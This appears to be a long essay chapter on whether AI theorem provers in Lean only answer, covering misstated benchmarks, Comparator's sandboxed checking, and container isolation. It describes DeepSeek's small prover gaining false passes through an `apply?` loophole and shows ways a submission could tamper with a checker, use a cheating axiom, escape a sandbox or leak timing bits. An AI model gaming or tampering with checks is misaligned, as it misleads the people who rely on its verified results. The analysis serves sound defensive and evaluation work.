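If mathematicians mainly want to check proofs, Lean could be restricted to checking them. Lean users have discussed this since at least 2022. In *algorithm for avoiding having my hard drive wiped*, Buzzard (2022) said he had 20 student projects to mark. Before opening any of them, he was searching the files for a command that runs code, and he asked whether that was enough. Carneiro replied that running Lean code was "completely unsafe" without outside protection. He also posted a harmless demonstration that started another program without using any of the words people had suggested searching for. Buzzard had considered searching for files that import Lean's input and output library, but found that one of Mathlib's own core files imported it. Someone else mentioned that Agda, another proof assistant, has a `--safe` option that forbids system calls.

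That discussion concerned Lean 3, an earlier version. In June 2025, a user proposed a similar option for Lean 4 in the forum thread *lockdown mode* (2025). By default, Lean would block all side effects, including access to files, other programs and the internet. The user argued that people mostly use Lean as a proof assistant, and that as more mathematical libraries appeared, they should be able to install one without risking a virus or data theft. The proposal would later let each package declare the permissions it needed.

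Henrik Böving replied that anyone could already run Lean inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what code can do. Jovan Gerbscheid thought that most users wouldn't bother, although they might well run untrusted code, so a built-in safety net made sense. Böving then objected more fundamentally that Lean couldn't reliably enforce the restriction itself, because a hostile author could attach C code to a compiled tactic, and that code could contact the operating system directly even if Lean tried to forbid it. Only the operating system could reliably stop it. He doubted that Windows could do this as Linux can, but the proposer soon found that the Chrome browser relies on a suitable Windows mechanism.

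Arthur Paulino, who didn't oppose the idea, compared Lean with Rust, a programming language whose packages can include a build script. This script runs when someone compiles the package and can do just as much damage. He added that the risk is at least more contained in Rust, whereas in Lean it is spread across the code base. Reviewers of a Rust package know to check build scripts closely, but harmful Lean code could be in any file, even one about prime numbers.

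Rust users have reached similar conclusions about enforcement. A contributor to *Build Security*, a discussion on a Rust forum, argues that any sandbox for compile-time code has to be outside the language, since Rust's security model isn't designed to defend against malicious source code. Another contributor reports that, the last they heard, Rust's security team didn't want to officially treat the compiler as a barrier against untrusted code. *Cargo security wishlist* (2026) nevertheless proposes something close to lockdown mode. Build scripts and procedural macros (programs that generate code during compilation) would run in a restricted WebAssembly environment unless the user explicitly trusted the package.

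WebAssembly is a format for programs that can reach the outside world only through functions supplied by whatever runs them. This kind of restriction doesn't depend on the operating system, so Böving's argument applies to Lean as it stands, not to programming languages in general. Designers could enforce the rule themselves if they gave up arbitrary C code and the other ways around the type system, but they would lose some of the speed and flexibility that led people to write tactics in Lean.

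The proposal ended because of concerns about maintenance. Markus Himmel warned that Lean's developers already struggled at times to support four platforms, and that a feature that worked differently on each would need a very good plan for long-term maintenance. The proposer decided to pursue another form of isolation that would be less work to maintain.

### Whether honest mathematics uses these powers

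Mathematicians may feel that none of this concerns them, since a proof about prime numbers has no obvious reason to open a network connection. The record largely supports this view. Carneiro wrote in 2022 that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to distribute malicious software written in Lean. According to *Elaboration and Compilation*, the code that elaborates terms and commands rarely has side effects. In December 2026 Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to, although his observation concerns tricking the checker rather than side effects in general.

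But legitimate proofs sometimes use these powers. The exceptions mentioned in the reference manual are tactics that call external tools or solvers. Lean's `bv_decide`, for example, proves facts about fixed-length binary numbers by starting a separate SAT solver and then verifying the evidence it returns. Mathlib's `polyrith` tactic sent algebra problems over the internet to a server running SageMath and used the reply to construct a proof. A default that blocked all side effects would have stopped both tactics too, unless users made exceptions.

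Moreover, the objection is about the proofs that people keep, but a prover also runs the attempts it discards. A tree search might run 3,200 tactics and end with a proof that uses 10 of them. Even if those 10 are ordinary mathematics, one of the other 3,190, which ran with the same permissions, could have changed a file before it failed, and the proof term would show no trace of this. Not every attempt is mathematics, since the models in *h1* also tried to look around the file system.

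Because of this uncertainty, Lean's developers recommend different precautions for honest and malicious proofs in *Validating a Lean Proof*, and they put AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. An honest author may make mistakes but won't deliberately get around the system, and nobody can assume this about a model's code without reviewing it. Putting the proofs in this category doesn't require the developers to believe that the model has bad intentions.

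The objection succeeds for a prover like *Nazrin*, which has a fixed list of tactics. If none of those tactics writes files or uses the network, no sequence of them will either, however original the proof. There is no such guarantee for a prover that writes its own tactics as free text, even if every proof it has produced so far was legitimate mathematics.

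## When a search passes the check without a proof

Provers have sometimes passed a check without proving what people wanted. Whether such a case counts against the answers-only claim depends on how the prover got the false pass. It can give a valid proof of a statement that someone formalized wrongly. It can write text that triggers a fault in the checker, which then wrongly reports a pass. Or it can tamper with the check by running code that changes the checking program. Misstated theorems and checker faults produce wrong answers, and a better statement or checker fixes them. Tampering fits the ordinary notion of an act because it changes the state of a machine.

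### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

One problem in MiniF2F is to find the (6x + 2)th power of the fourth root of 11, given that its (3x − 3)th power is 1/5. The answer is 121/25, because squaring 1/5 gives 1/25, and the eight remaining factors of the fourth root multiply to 121. A widely used Lean version wrote the fourth root as `11 ^ (1 / 4)`. Lean treated 1 and 4 as natural numbers, whose division rounds down, so the exponent was 0 and the "fourth root" was 1. As a result, the assumption became 1 = 1/5.

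The formal theorem had a false assumption, from which anything follows, so it was true and easy to prove. In *ProverBench*, a forum thread that Rute (2025) started, Thomas Zhu pointed out that the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had proved it by deriving a contradiction. A rival model, Kimina-Prover, hadn't proved it, and neither model's developers had noticed the mistake.

The thread is mainly about ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with the model. One problem concerns a linear function T with T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5. The Lean file states these facts as axioms about every linear function, including the one that sends everything to 0. A prover can therefore derive 0 = 3, and from that prove any statement.

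People can also leave part of a statement for the prover to complete. Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers for judging submitted proofs, allows a challenge to contain blank definitions. Suppose someone wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. They leave a proposition called `ChallengeSolution` blank and ask for a proof that the hypothesis holds exactly when `ChallengeSolution` does. They want the prover to fill in `True` or `False`, but the documentation for Lean's *Comparator* describes a way to dodge the question:

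```lean
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := RiemannHypothesis
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := Iff.rfl
```

The theorem now states that the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the kernel correctly accepts it. Alpöge and Claude's proof of November 2026 showed that the informative answer is `True`, but even the shortened version of that proof takes 76,000 lines. Comparator can confirm that the new definition has the right name and type and uses only permitted axioms. It can't check whether the definition is informative, so Lean's developers say that another verifier, possibly a human, must always check such solutions.

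The argument for the answers-only claim relies on the premise that people settle the theorem's statement before the search begins. A blank definition weakens that premise because the prover completes the statement. This is a small version of what alarmed Bob when Alice suggested letting the AI propose theorems. Even so, the prover has only returned text, which counts as an answer even if it is wrong or empty.

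The same goes for the fourth root of 11, where the mistake was in the file before the search started. A mathematician could have written the same proof and then reported the error. Proofs like this can be useful because they reveal mistakes that people have missed. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) recounts how Aristotle solved a version of Erdős problem 124 that was weaker than the one Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the trivial proof appeared.

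### How many statements are wrong

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used Lean benchmarks, including copies and corrected versions, for a total of 13 variants and 10,318 problems. Their checkers are Lean metaprograms that look for patterns known to cause trouble. For example, dividing by zero in Lean gives 0, so when a checker finds a division, it tries to prove that the divisor can't be zero and reports the division only if that proof attempt fails.

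The checkers reported 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, they also produced evidence that a machine can check, such as a counterexample to the theorem or a contradiction in its assumptions. The table gives the results for some of the variants.

| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Certified defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath, full set | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| MiniF2F, an early Lean 4 version | 488 | 79 | 13 |
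| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, corrected by hand | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

Most findings are warnings that someone should look at a statement, and a single problem can have several. The totals also count a problem once for each variant that contains it, so they aren't error rates. ProverBench has so many certified defects largely because of its axioms, which account for 199 findings.

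Many defects make a problem impossible instead of easy. A FormalMath problem asks for a proof that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. This is true, since b = a + 2 always works. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, where subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. When a = 1, a² + 1 is 2, but no b gives 2 in Lean. With b = 1, for example, Lean computes 1 − 4 + 5 as 0 + 5 = 5. The formal statement is therefore false and has no valid proof.

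To measure the effect on scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 problems with certified defects. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter prover went from solving none of them to solving three, and Kimina-Prover went from none to two. Corrections can also lower scores. The provers they tested did worse on ProofNet# than on the original ProofNet, some of whose statements were weaker than the textbook exercises. The two effects can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that a benchmark is sound.

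Automated review can find many of these mistakes, but it can't replace human judgment. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its reports were correct. A reviewer would have to dismiss about three false alarms for each real error.

The audit also covers loopholes in evaluation, where the statement is correct but the checking procedure accepts something it shouldn't. Benchmark files usually mark a missing proof with `sorry`, which adds the statement to Lean's store as if someone had proved it, so a prover could cite the statement as its own proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword `proof_wanted`, which records a statement without letting proofs use it. They also recommend banning axioms from problem files, recording the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib, and turning off a feature that silently accepts undeclared variables. For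 checking, they recommend using up-to-date versions of Lean, inspecting the axioms behind every proof, and verifying as strictly as possible during training.

### A theorem that never reached the kernel

The best-known loophole came to light in 2025, after DeepSeek released its prover that April in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that the large model had solved 49 of PutnamBench's 658 problems, which come from an undergraduate mathematics competition. To their surprise, the small model solved 13 problems that the large one hadn't, which would have brought the total to 62.

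The small model did this when it wrote proofs without first reasoning in words. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 23 problems without this reasoning and 11 with it, although reasoning improved its results on other benchmarks. Ren and colleagues noticed that its proofs often used `Cardinal.toNat`, which converts the size of a set into a natural number, and described this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning".

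The day after the release, Wang Jingting tried the small model and noticed that both sample proofs in the paper's appendix relied on `apply?`, according to *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a forum thread that Jiang (2025) started. This tactic searches the library for facts that might help with a goal. If it can't close the goal, it prints suggestions and fills the gap with `sorry`, and Lean normally warns that the proof is incomplete.

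DeepSeek used Lean 4.9.0, from the previous summer. In that version, `apply?` could leave a gap in a proof without recording an error. If the proof also contained a mismatch in universe levels, which Lean uses to arrange types in a hierarchy, Lean stopped before it added the theorem to its store or issued a warning about the gap. `Cardinal.toNat` could cause such a mismatch. A former member of the DeepSeek team said that the previous model's checking program relied on Lean's messages and that the new one should have worked the same way. If so, it would have passed a proof that produced no errors or warnings.

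The affected theorems never reached the kernel, so it hadn't accepted a false one. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) counted at least three affected proofs, one from MiniF2F and two of the small model's PutnamBench solutions. Asking Lean which axioms the theorems used would have revealed that the theorems didn't exist. Rechecking the compiled files with the kernel wouldn't have been enough, because the kernel can't reject a theorem that is missing. One forum user therefore ran SafeVerify, a tool that compares a submission with the theorems it must contain, on DeepSeek's published MiniF2F solutions. It found one bad proof, which was already known. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

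DeepSeek's PutnamBench total later fell from 49 to 47 because two theorems had been misstated, not because of the bug. The PutnamBench proofs that used the bug came from the small model, which hadn't contributed to the 49. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark, ran SafeVerify on all 49 proofs, and all of them passed. He also compared the formal statements with the original problems and found small mistakes in two of the statements that made them much easier than intended. After he sent DeepSeek the corrected statements, the total stood at 47 of 657, the figure that *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2026) cites.

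A revised version of DeepSeek's paper acknowledged that the small model had used the bug, and said the pattern was absent from the large model's outputs. But the large model may also have used it. A participant in Jiang's thread observed that the revised paper credits the large model with one fewer MiniF2F solution in the category that contained the bad proof.

### What an audit removes

DeepSeek's small model kept producing such proofs when other people used it. Vamshi and Yang, whose tree search over plans in ordinary language is described above, tested it and two other provers on four benchmarks. They ran everything in Lean 4.15.0, which does add the incomplete theorem to its store but lists `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`, among its dependencies. Their server checked for compilation errors and the word `sorry`, but it missed these proofs. They then used Lean to list the axioms behind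 every proof that had compiled.

| Method on PutnamBench | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proofs, no search | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Complete proofs, no search | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Without the audit, quadrupling the number of complete proofs seemed to solve five more problems, but the true gain was one. Tree search still did better after the audit, although it also produced more false passes, 19 compared with 8 at the larger budget.

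The search's design may partly explain the difference, because a false pass makes a branch look more promising. At the smaller budget, the search writes two complete proofs for each new step of a plan, so a single false pass earns half of the available reward for compiling. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the extra false passes to the search and suggest only that search could multiply an exploit that a model already uses. Their PutnamBench figures come from a single run of each method. The other two provers produced no successful proofs with this defect on any benchmark.

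Vamshi and Yang conclude that evaluations need auditing at the level of the kernel. Asking Lean to list a proof's axioms is a weaker test, because the command that prints the list isn't part of the kernel. While investigating the DeepSeek case, Zhu found that Lean 4.19 could report that a theorem used no axioms even when its proof had a gap, although it also printed an error. Exporting the proof and checking it with a separate kernel avoids relying on that command.

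### Changing the checker while it runs

The `apply?` proofs passed because of a mistake in Lean's code, which they did not change. A Lean file can also run programs during elaboration, and if the kernel runs in the same process, those programs share its memory. A malicious program could go further and tamper with the check by altering the store of accepted theorems or the message that reports the verdict, so the verdict could be wrong even if the kernel's rules were correct.

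On July 22, 2026, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a soundness bug, a flaw that lets the kernel accept a proof of something false. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to Lean's release note (2026), a malicious metaprogram could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, or of any other theorem. This sounds worse than the DeepSeek case, where the kernel worked correctly.

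The developers nevertheless said that the bug created no new line of attack. Exploiting it required a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, and such a metaprogram already had more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted. The bug didn't affect Comparator, which runs the final check in a separate process from the submission's code. The fix removed one flaw in the kernel, but tampering remains possible wherever untrusted code and the kernel share a process.

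We can tell tampering from a wrong answer by what would fix the problem. If a prover has proved a misstated theorem, someone can correct the statement. If it has exploited the `apply?` bug, a sound checker will reject the same file. Neither case requires any other repair to the computer that gave the false pass. After tampering, that computer may keep passing other people's false proofs until someone restarts the process. Installing a better kernel won't help if hostile code can still reach it.

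Tampering can be an act even if its effects last only an instant. A shopkeeper who presses a thumb on the scale has done something to it, even though the pointer springs back. If the process ends after one file, the altered memory disappears, much as a tactic's changes do when a search drops a branch. Tampering still differs from a discarded tactic because it changes the instrument people use to judge the prover's work, rather than a proof state they gave it to work on.

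The damage is the same whether or not the prover intended anything, as with the enumerating program that deletes a file. Under Davidson's test, intention affects only whether the tampering was the prover's own act.

### Text that works only on a faulty reader

The contrast between text and running code becomes less clear when the software that reads the text is faulty. Suppose a prover outputs a string that contains no commands. A sound checker would reject it, but this checker has a bug that lets the string have an effect. It is then unclear whether the prover has given an answer or done something to the machine.

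Every input changes the state of the program that reads it, so a change of state alone can't make the string an act. It seems more useful to ask whether the checker is still running the program its developers wrote. In the DeepSeek case, Lean was still running that program, but it reached a bad result because some of the program's instructions were wrong. A string that passes this way is a wrong answer, like one that a careless examiner marks as correct.

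Some bugs let a string do more than pass the check. An oversized or malformed input can cause a program to overwrite its own memory, and an attacker who understands the bug can use this to replace the program's instructions. The malformed compiled files mentioned earlier pose this kind of risk. If a string changes what the checker does, or makes it delete a file, the effect on the machine is the same as if a tactic had done it. If the prover sent the string in order to delete the file, deleting it was the prover's action by Davidson's test, just as the queen killed the king by moving her hand.

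So we can't tell whether a string is merely an answer by looking at the string alone, because that depends partly on what reads it. Some cases will be borderline, such as a string that overwrites only the single bit where a program stores its verdict.

A supporter of the answers-only claim could reply that any harm came through the prover's output, so the search itself had no other effect. That is true, but the argument also depends on only a checked proof, or a verdict on one, leaving the system. Here an unchecked string caused harm while the checker was still reading it. The argument works only if the checker handles every candidate safely, including those it rejects. It is more realistic to expect this of a Metamath verifier of a few hundred lines than of the whole of Lean.

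### Whether the model chose the loophole

Training could have led DeepSeek's model to repeat false passes without the model choosing to cheat. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO, the method described earlier, using 32 attempts at each theorem. Suppose 31 attempts fail and one gets a false pass. The false pass then has an advantage of about +5.57 and each failure about −0.18. A genuine proof in its place would have the same advantage, so training would make either one more likely to recur. On a theorem too hard for the model to prove, a false pass might be the only attempt that receives a reward.

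DeepSeek also trained its models on collections of their own successful proofs, which could reinforce a false pass in the same way. Neither method requires the model to know that the checker has a bug. One participant in Rute's discussion said of reinforcement learning in general that a model that finds an exploit will use it, because "as far as it is concerned it is outputting correct proofs."

The evidence that training reinforced this loophole is good but indirect. The former DeepSeek researcher hadn't seen `apply?` in any proof by the previous model. Zhu at first thought the combination with universe levels was a coincidence, but changed his mind after noticing that the small model brought in `Cardinal.toNat` "completely out of the blue", in a problem where it served no mathematical purpose. But Rute wondered why the model didn't use the trick far more often if it could close any goal.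 Another participant suggested that training hadn't gone on long enough for the trick to become dominant.

Whether the false proof was a choice depends on what "choice" means. In the reinforcement learning sense, it was as much a choice as any other proof, because the model's policy selected the text. The false pass was also a selected effect, meaning one that a system produces because of what it brings about. The pattern became common because it brought a reward, whereas the heat from the processor did not contribute to its spread.

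To choose to cheat, the model would have to distinguish a false pass from a real one and prefer the false one, or at least not care which it got. It wouldn't learn that distinction from a training signal that rewards both equally, although it might pick it up elsewhere. The behavior Vamshi and Yang observed looks more like a habit than a plan, because the small model sometimes wrote the same pattern on MiniF2F and the physics benchmarks, where it never produced a successful false proof.

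A model can keep habits of this kind after the bug that produced them is fixed. An audit can remove false passes from a score, but it doesn't change the weights that make them likely. This is a good reason to use the strictest checker during training, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend, and not only when reporting results.

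## What a sandbox around a prover does

People who run provers can't inspect every line of code that a model writes, so many of them run it in a sandbox, which limits what the code can read, change or contact. Sandboxing bears on the fourth premise of the answers-only claim, which is that a search affects the world only through its output. The premise is false of an agent with a shell on someone's laptop, but the agent's owners may be able to make it true by running the agent in a sealed container.

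### Honest and malicious proofs

The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious rather than honest. An honest proof may contain bugs, but not code that clearly serves only to bypass the system, such as an option that turns off kernel checking. Malicious code is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the computer.

A check designed for honest mistakes may not be enough for AI-generated proofs, as the false passes by DeepSeek's small prover showed.

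The manual describes four checks, from the most convenient to the strictest:

| Check | What the user does | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks | Looks beside the theorem in the editor | Catches unfinished proofs and honest bugs in tactics |
| `#print axioms` | Lists the axioms behind the theorem | Catches extra axioms, and gaps in earlier theorems that the proof uses |
| lean4checker | Replays the compiled files through the kernel | Catches theorems that a metaprogram added without a kernel check |
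| Comparator | Builds the proof in a sandbox and compares it with a trusted statement | Catches deliberate deception, such as notation with a changed meaning |

lean4checker protects against hostile code much less than Comparator does. A user runs lean4checker after building the project, and by then any hostile code in the project has already run. The manual warns that if that code has taken over the computer, no further meaningful checks are possible, since the attacker could have changed lean4checker too.

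The Lean Language Reference reserves Comparator for high-risk cases. An older version gives two examples, proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards. The current version adds "unaligned AI".

### Comparator, step by step

Henrik Böving wrote Comparator at the organization that develops Lean, originally for a series of competitions in which AI systems solve olympiad problems. Before Comparator's release, *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025) listed the exploits Rute knew of. A submission could change the meaning of a theorem's notation, switch off the kernel, insert fake theorems into Lean's store, or crash Lean in a way that kept a theorem from reaching the store. Böving replied that his design trusts the file with the statement and assumes that the submission is "arbitrarily evil".

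Someone who wants a proof that 0 + n = n writes a trusted file called the challenge, with a gap where the proof should be:

```lean
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := sorry
```

The prover submits a file containing the same theorem with a proof. Lean's documentation describes what Comparator then does:

1. It builds the challenge and the submission, each in a sandbox. Code in the sandbox can read the whole file system but can write only to the project's build folder and to the system's device files.
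2. A separate program, also in a sandbox, exports each compiled file as data.
3. Comparator checks that the two theorems have the same statement and that every definition behind the statement is identical in both exports. A submission can't pass by redefining addition.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, normally Lean's three standard ones.
5. It replays the whole submission through the kernel, outside the sandbox.

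Böving explains that the export protects Comparator from malformed compiled files. Lean's compiled files contain memory addresses that a program follows without checking when it loads the files. If Comparator loaded a malformed file, an attacker might make it print "accept". Because the export runs in a separate process, an attacker can take over only the exporter, which can do nothing except send text to Comparator.

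The kernel runs inside Comparator's own process. According to the documentation, this is safe because the submission is only data by then. At worst, the submission could trigger a bug that makes the kernel accept a false proof, and running the kernel in a separate process would not prevent that.

All this isolation takes time. Böving reported that checking one recent proof of an Erdős problem took about 20 seconds on a single processor core, including a recheck of Mathlib. The code that compares the statements and axioms is 176 lines long, and building and exporting the files safely takes most of the time. He considered 20 seconds acceptable for a final check but guessed that training would need checks that take a second or less.

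Axiom's *verify_proof*, a checking service from a company that works on AI for mathematics, takes the opposite approach. To handle many proofs quickly, it relies on Lean behaving correctly while processing the submission. According to its documentation, a creative adversary could use metaprogramming to make an invalid proof look valid, so users with untrusted code should use slower tools that isolate it. Rute wanted a fast checker that was also hard to fool. Otherwise, he warned, people would unknowingly train models to exploit weaknesses in the parts of Lean outside the kernel.

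### What Comparator takes for granted

Comparator's documentation promises a correct verdict only under six assumptions:

- The user controls or trusts the project's build settings and everything the challenge imports.
- The user has not already compiled the submission, or any other hostile file, on the same system.
- The user has installed the programs that create the sandbox and export the files.
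- The sandbox works, and the submission doesn't exploit a bug to escape from it.
- The kernel is correct.
- The user doesn't run Comparator from a privileged account, such as an administrator's.

A user can easily break the assumption about compiling by accident. Opening the submission in an editor may run code that changes the challenge file. Comparator could then work as designed and confirm that the submission proves the altered statement.

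These assumptions describe much of Comparator's trusted base. According to the documentation, the base also includes the operating system and the hardware, since the sandbox relies on both. This is a practical concern because the sandboxing tool has a known weakness. The documentation's recommended command includes an extra restriction to guard against it, and a fix is expected in Linux 7.1.

Comparator at first used only Lean's official kernel, so users had to assume that kernel was correct. They can now add nanoda, the independent Rust kernel that also accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and then they need only one of the two to be correct.

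A bug from July 2026 shows both the value and the limits of a second kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that Ramana Kumar found a way for a malicious metaprogram to make Lean's kernel accept a proof of anything, even when the user checked it with Comparator. The false proof survived the export, so the sandbox gave no protection. Nanoda, the second kernel, didn't have this bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that one false proof could exploit both bugs and pass both kernels.

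Most of the kernel bugs from that summer could not pass through the export. The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), list six fixes for known or possible soundness bugs, only two of which affected Comparator users. The other four could not affect Comparator's verdict because the hostile program ran in a separate process.

Lean's developers have since made the strict check easier to use. In December 2025, Rute (2025), in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, described the tool as a beta version at best. Lean's timeline dates the tool's launch to June 2026, and it now comes with Lean. The `--paranoid` option runs several independently written kernels, and the manual recommends it whenever a proof might be malicious. *Lean Eval*, a public benchmark that Lean's developers run, always requires both Lean's kernel and nanoda.

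### Two evaluations and what leaves each container

When the prover is an agent with a shell, it can also change things while it searches, so sandboxing the check is not enough. The two Epoch AI benchmarks described earlier therefore put the agent in its own container, but they differ in how they check its output.

In OEIS Open, the benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, Adamczewski split each attempt across three containers, none with network access:

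```
agent container      shell, text editor, Lean, Mathlib
      |
      |  Lean source text
      v
compile container    clean copy of Lean and Mathlib
      |
      |  compiled file
      v
scorer container     trusted statement, SafeVerify
      |
      v
pass or fail
```

*SafeVerify* is an older tool with the same purpose as Comparator. It takes two compiled files, one with the required statements and one from the prover, and replays both through the kernel. It then checks that the prover's file contains each required theorem with the same name and type, and rejects any axiom beyond the standard three. According to its documentation, it doesn't guard against code that changes the file system during compilation, so the files are best compiled in a sandbox, which the compile container provides.

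In this design, the scorer has to load a compiled file that hostile code may have helped produce, a kind of file that Comparator avoids loading. Adamczewski therefore lists SafeVerify and the container isolation, along with the kernel, as things users still have to trust.

As a cross-check, Adamczewski ran Comparator on all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions, and the number of resolved conjectures fell from 147 to 144. Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures, which Adamczewski attributes to an unusual defect in the conjectures' Lean statements. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources. So the lower count isn't evidence that the model tampered.

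FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark of 68 harder problems, uses Comparator from the start. Adamczewski and Bloom need only two containers because Comparator brings its own sandbox:

```
agent container       shell, text editor, Lean, Mathlib
      |
      |  Lean source text
      v
comparator container  clean copy of Lean and Mathlib
      |
      |  inside a sandbox: build and export
      |  outside it: compare, check axioms, replay
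      v
pass or fail
```

The agent can spend up to $300 and 72 hours on each problem. It can run any command in its container, write Python programs, use the algebra system SageMath and delegate work to subagents. Neither container has network access, so Adamczewski and Bloom put an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier inside the agent's container. The same library had made no difference to results on the integer sequences. That suggests isolation did little to hold the models back on those sequences, though a live search of newer papers might have helped more.

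### Why tampering inside the container is harmless

Suppose an agent can't prove a conjecture and decides to cheat. It opens its own copy of Mathlib and adds an axiom that proves everything:

```lean
axiom cheat (p : Prop) : p
```

The agent then submits a file that proves the conjecture in one line, with `cheat _`. Lean accepts this inside the agent's container, where the agent could also alter Lean so that it no longer reports the extra axiom. But the compile and comparator containers have their own clean copies of Mathlib, which don't define `cheat`, so Lean reports an unknown name there and the submission fails.

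Moving the axiom into the submitted file wouldn't help, because the file would then fail the axiom check. The agent could instead submit a program that tampers with the check during compilation, but the sandbox limits what that program can change, and the final kernel runs elsewhere. Only the submitted text can influence the verdict, and the agent could have written the same text without tampering with its own container. If the agent stops early because of the false success it created there, the tampering reduces its chances of passing.

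This works only if nothing except source text leaves the sandbox. If the evaluators copied the agent's whole project folder to save time, including compiled libraries, they would copy the altered Mathlib too. Sutherland guarded against a similar problem when he checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by comparing 8,322 Mathlib files and 378 files from other libraries byte for byte with the official versions. The Lean and Mathlib communities also reported that dozens of people had compiled the proof and obtained the same export. Tampering that affected only one of those computers would have produced a different export.

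Even source text can do harm after it has passed. Comparator guarantees that a submission proves the right theorem, but not that the file is safe to open. A valid proof of 0 + n = n could include a command to delete the user's documents. In the sandbox, the deletion fails, and if the code ignores the failure, the proof passes. A mathematician who later downloads the file and opens it in an editor would run the deletion command with access to their own documents. Adamczewski published the Lean files that passed, so people do handle such files outside the sandbox. They could avoid the danger by sharing the export, or by reading the source as plain text and compiling it only in another sandbox.

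### One command, two descriptions

Suppose an agent runs a command in its container that deletes a file of failed proof attempts. Inside the container, the deletion is as real as any other, and the agent can't consult the file later. From outside, the command is one step in a process that takes in a conjecture and returns some text.

Both descriptions are true of the same event, as in Davidson's example of the queen who killed the king by moving her hand. The sandbox limits which consequences a description can include. On a laptop, the same command might have destroyed a student's only copy of a thesis, and we could then describe the event as destroying the thesis. In the container, the command changes nothing outside, apart from any effect it has on the final text.

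A container works like a function's private table, but on a much larger scale. The function can create the table, overwrite it thousands of times and then return a number. To the rest of the program, the function is still pure, because nothing else reads the table. Haskell has a function, `runST`, for enclosing changes to memory in this way.

This suggests a way to restore the fourth premise:

1. Every change that the search makes stays inside the container.
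2. Nobody uses what is left in the container, and its owners delete it afterwards.
3. Only the submitted text leaves.

Therefore, the search has no effect on the world except through its output.

The answers-only claim also requires that the submitted text become a checked proof, so the owners need a second sandbox for compiling it. The argument depends too on what surrounds the model. The neural network runs outside the container, on servers that charge for each piece of text it processes, and a wrapper passes its commands to the container's shell. If the wrapper also passed some commands to another computer, sealing the container would accomplish little.

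With these additions, the argument seems largely right, but whether its fourth premise is true now depends on the particular installation. The same model could give the same commands in Adamczewski and Bloom's container and on an ordinary laptop, and the premise might be true in one case and false in the other. The answers-only claim was supposed to hold for any theorem prover because of what theorem proving is. The argument supports only the weaker claim that people can sometimes arrange for a prover to do nothing except answer.

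### What the sandbox cannot seal off

The container is itself part of the world. Its files are stored on a real disk, so an agent that deletes one has changed something outside itself. But a chess program also changes real memory when it tries out a move. If no one ever uses the altered files, it makes sense to treat the two kinds of change the same way.

This reply depends heavily on people discarding the container. If they reused it for the next problem, the next agent would start with a doctored copy of Mathlib. The earlier agent's tampering would then affect someone else's work, even though nothing had left the container. Comparator's rule against compiling hostile files beforehand guards against the same danger.

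A more serious objection is that the sandbox may fail, as some have. Anyone who relies on the restored premise has to trust the sandbox and the operating system and hardware beneath it, which is far more than the kernel alone. Adding kernels doesn't help, because they only guard against a wrong verdict. Five kernels could all correctly accept a proof after the code that came with it had escaped the sandbox and deleted the user's files.

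The objection also gets stronger as provers become more capable. The skill that lets AI models find bugs in proof checkers could also help them find bugs in sandboxes. A sandbox that reliably contains a small tactic generator might not contain a much more capable agent, and the answers-only claim is meant to cover both.

The timing of a submission can also convey information out of the sandbox. An attempt at an Erdős problem can end at any second within 72 hours. That gives 259,200 possible times, so if someone outside records when the submission arrives, its timing can carry about 18 bits. This is negligible beside the text of the proof, but Alice's design in the Arbital dialogue closed this channel by fixing the time of the answer, which a container alone doesn't do.

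A prover in a sandbox still spends real money. Adamczewski and Bloom tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI had published its prices, so their meter used the prices of an older model. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that stopped at the $300 limit had actually cost between $545 and $572. The agent could see only the meter, which showed about $160 when it had spent $300, and it paced its work by the meter. Adamczewski and Bloom later left one solution out of the model's score because it had cost $405.

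Supporters of the answers-only claim can treat time and cost as physical by-products, as they do with heat. That seems fair when a firm limit keeps them small. But the evaluators have to enforce the limit from outside the search, and in this case their meter was wrong. So for the sandbox to contain the search, the limits on time and spending must also work.

### Removing code from the proof language

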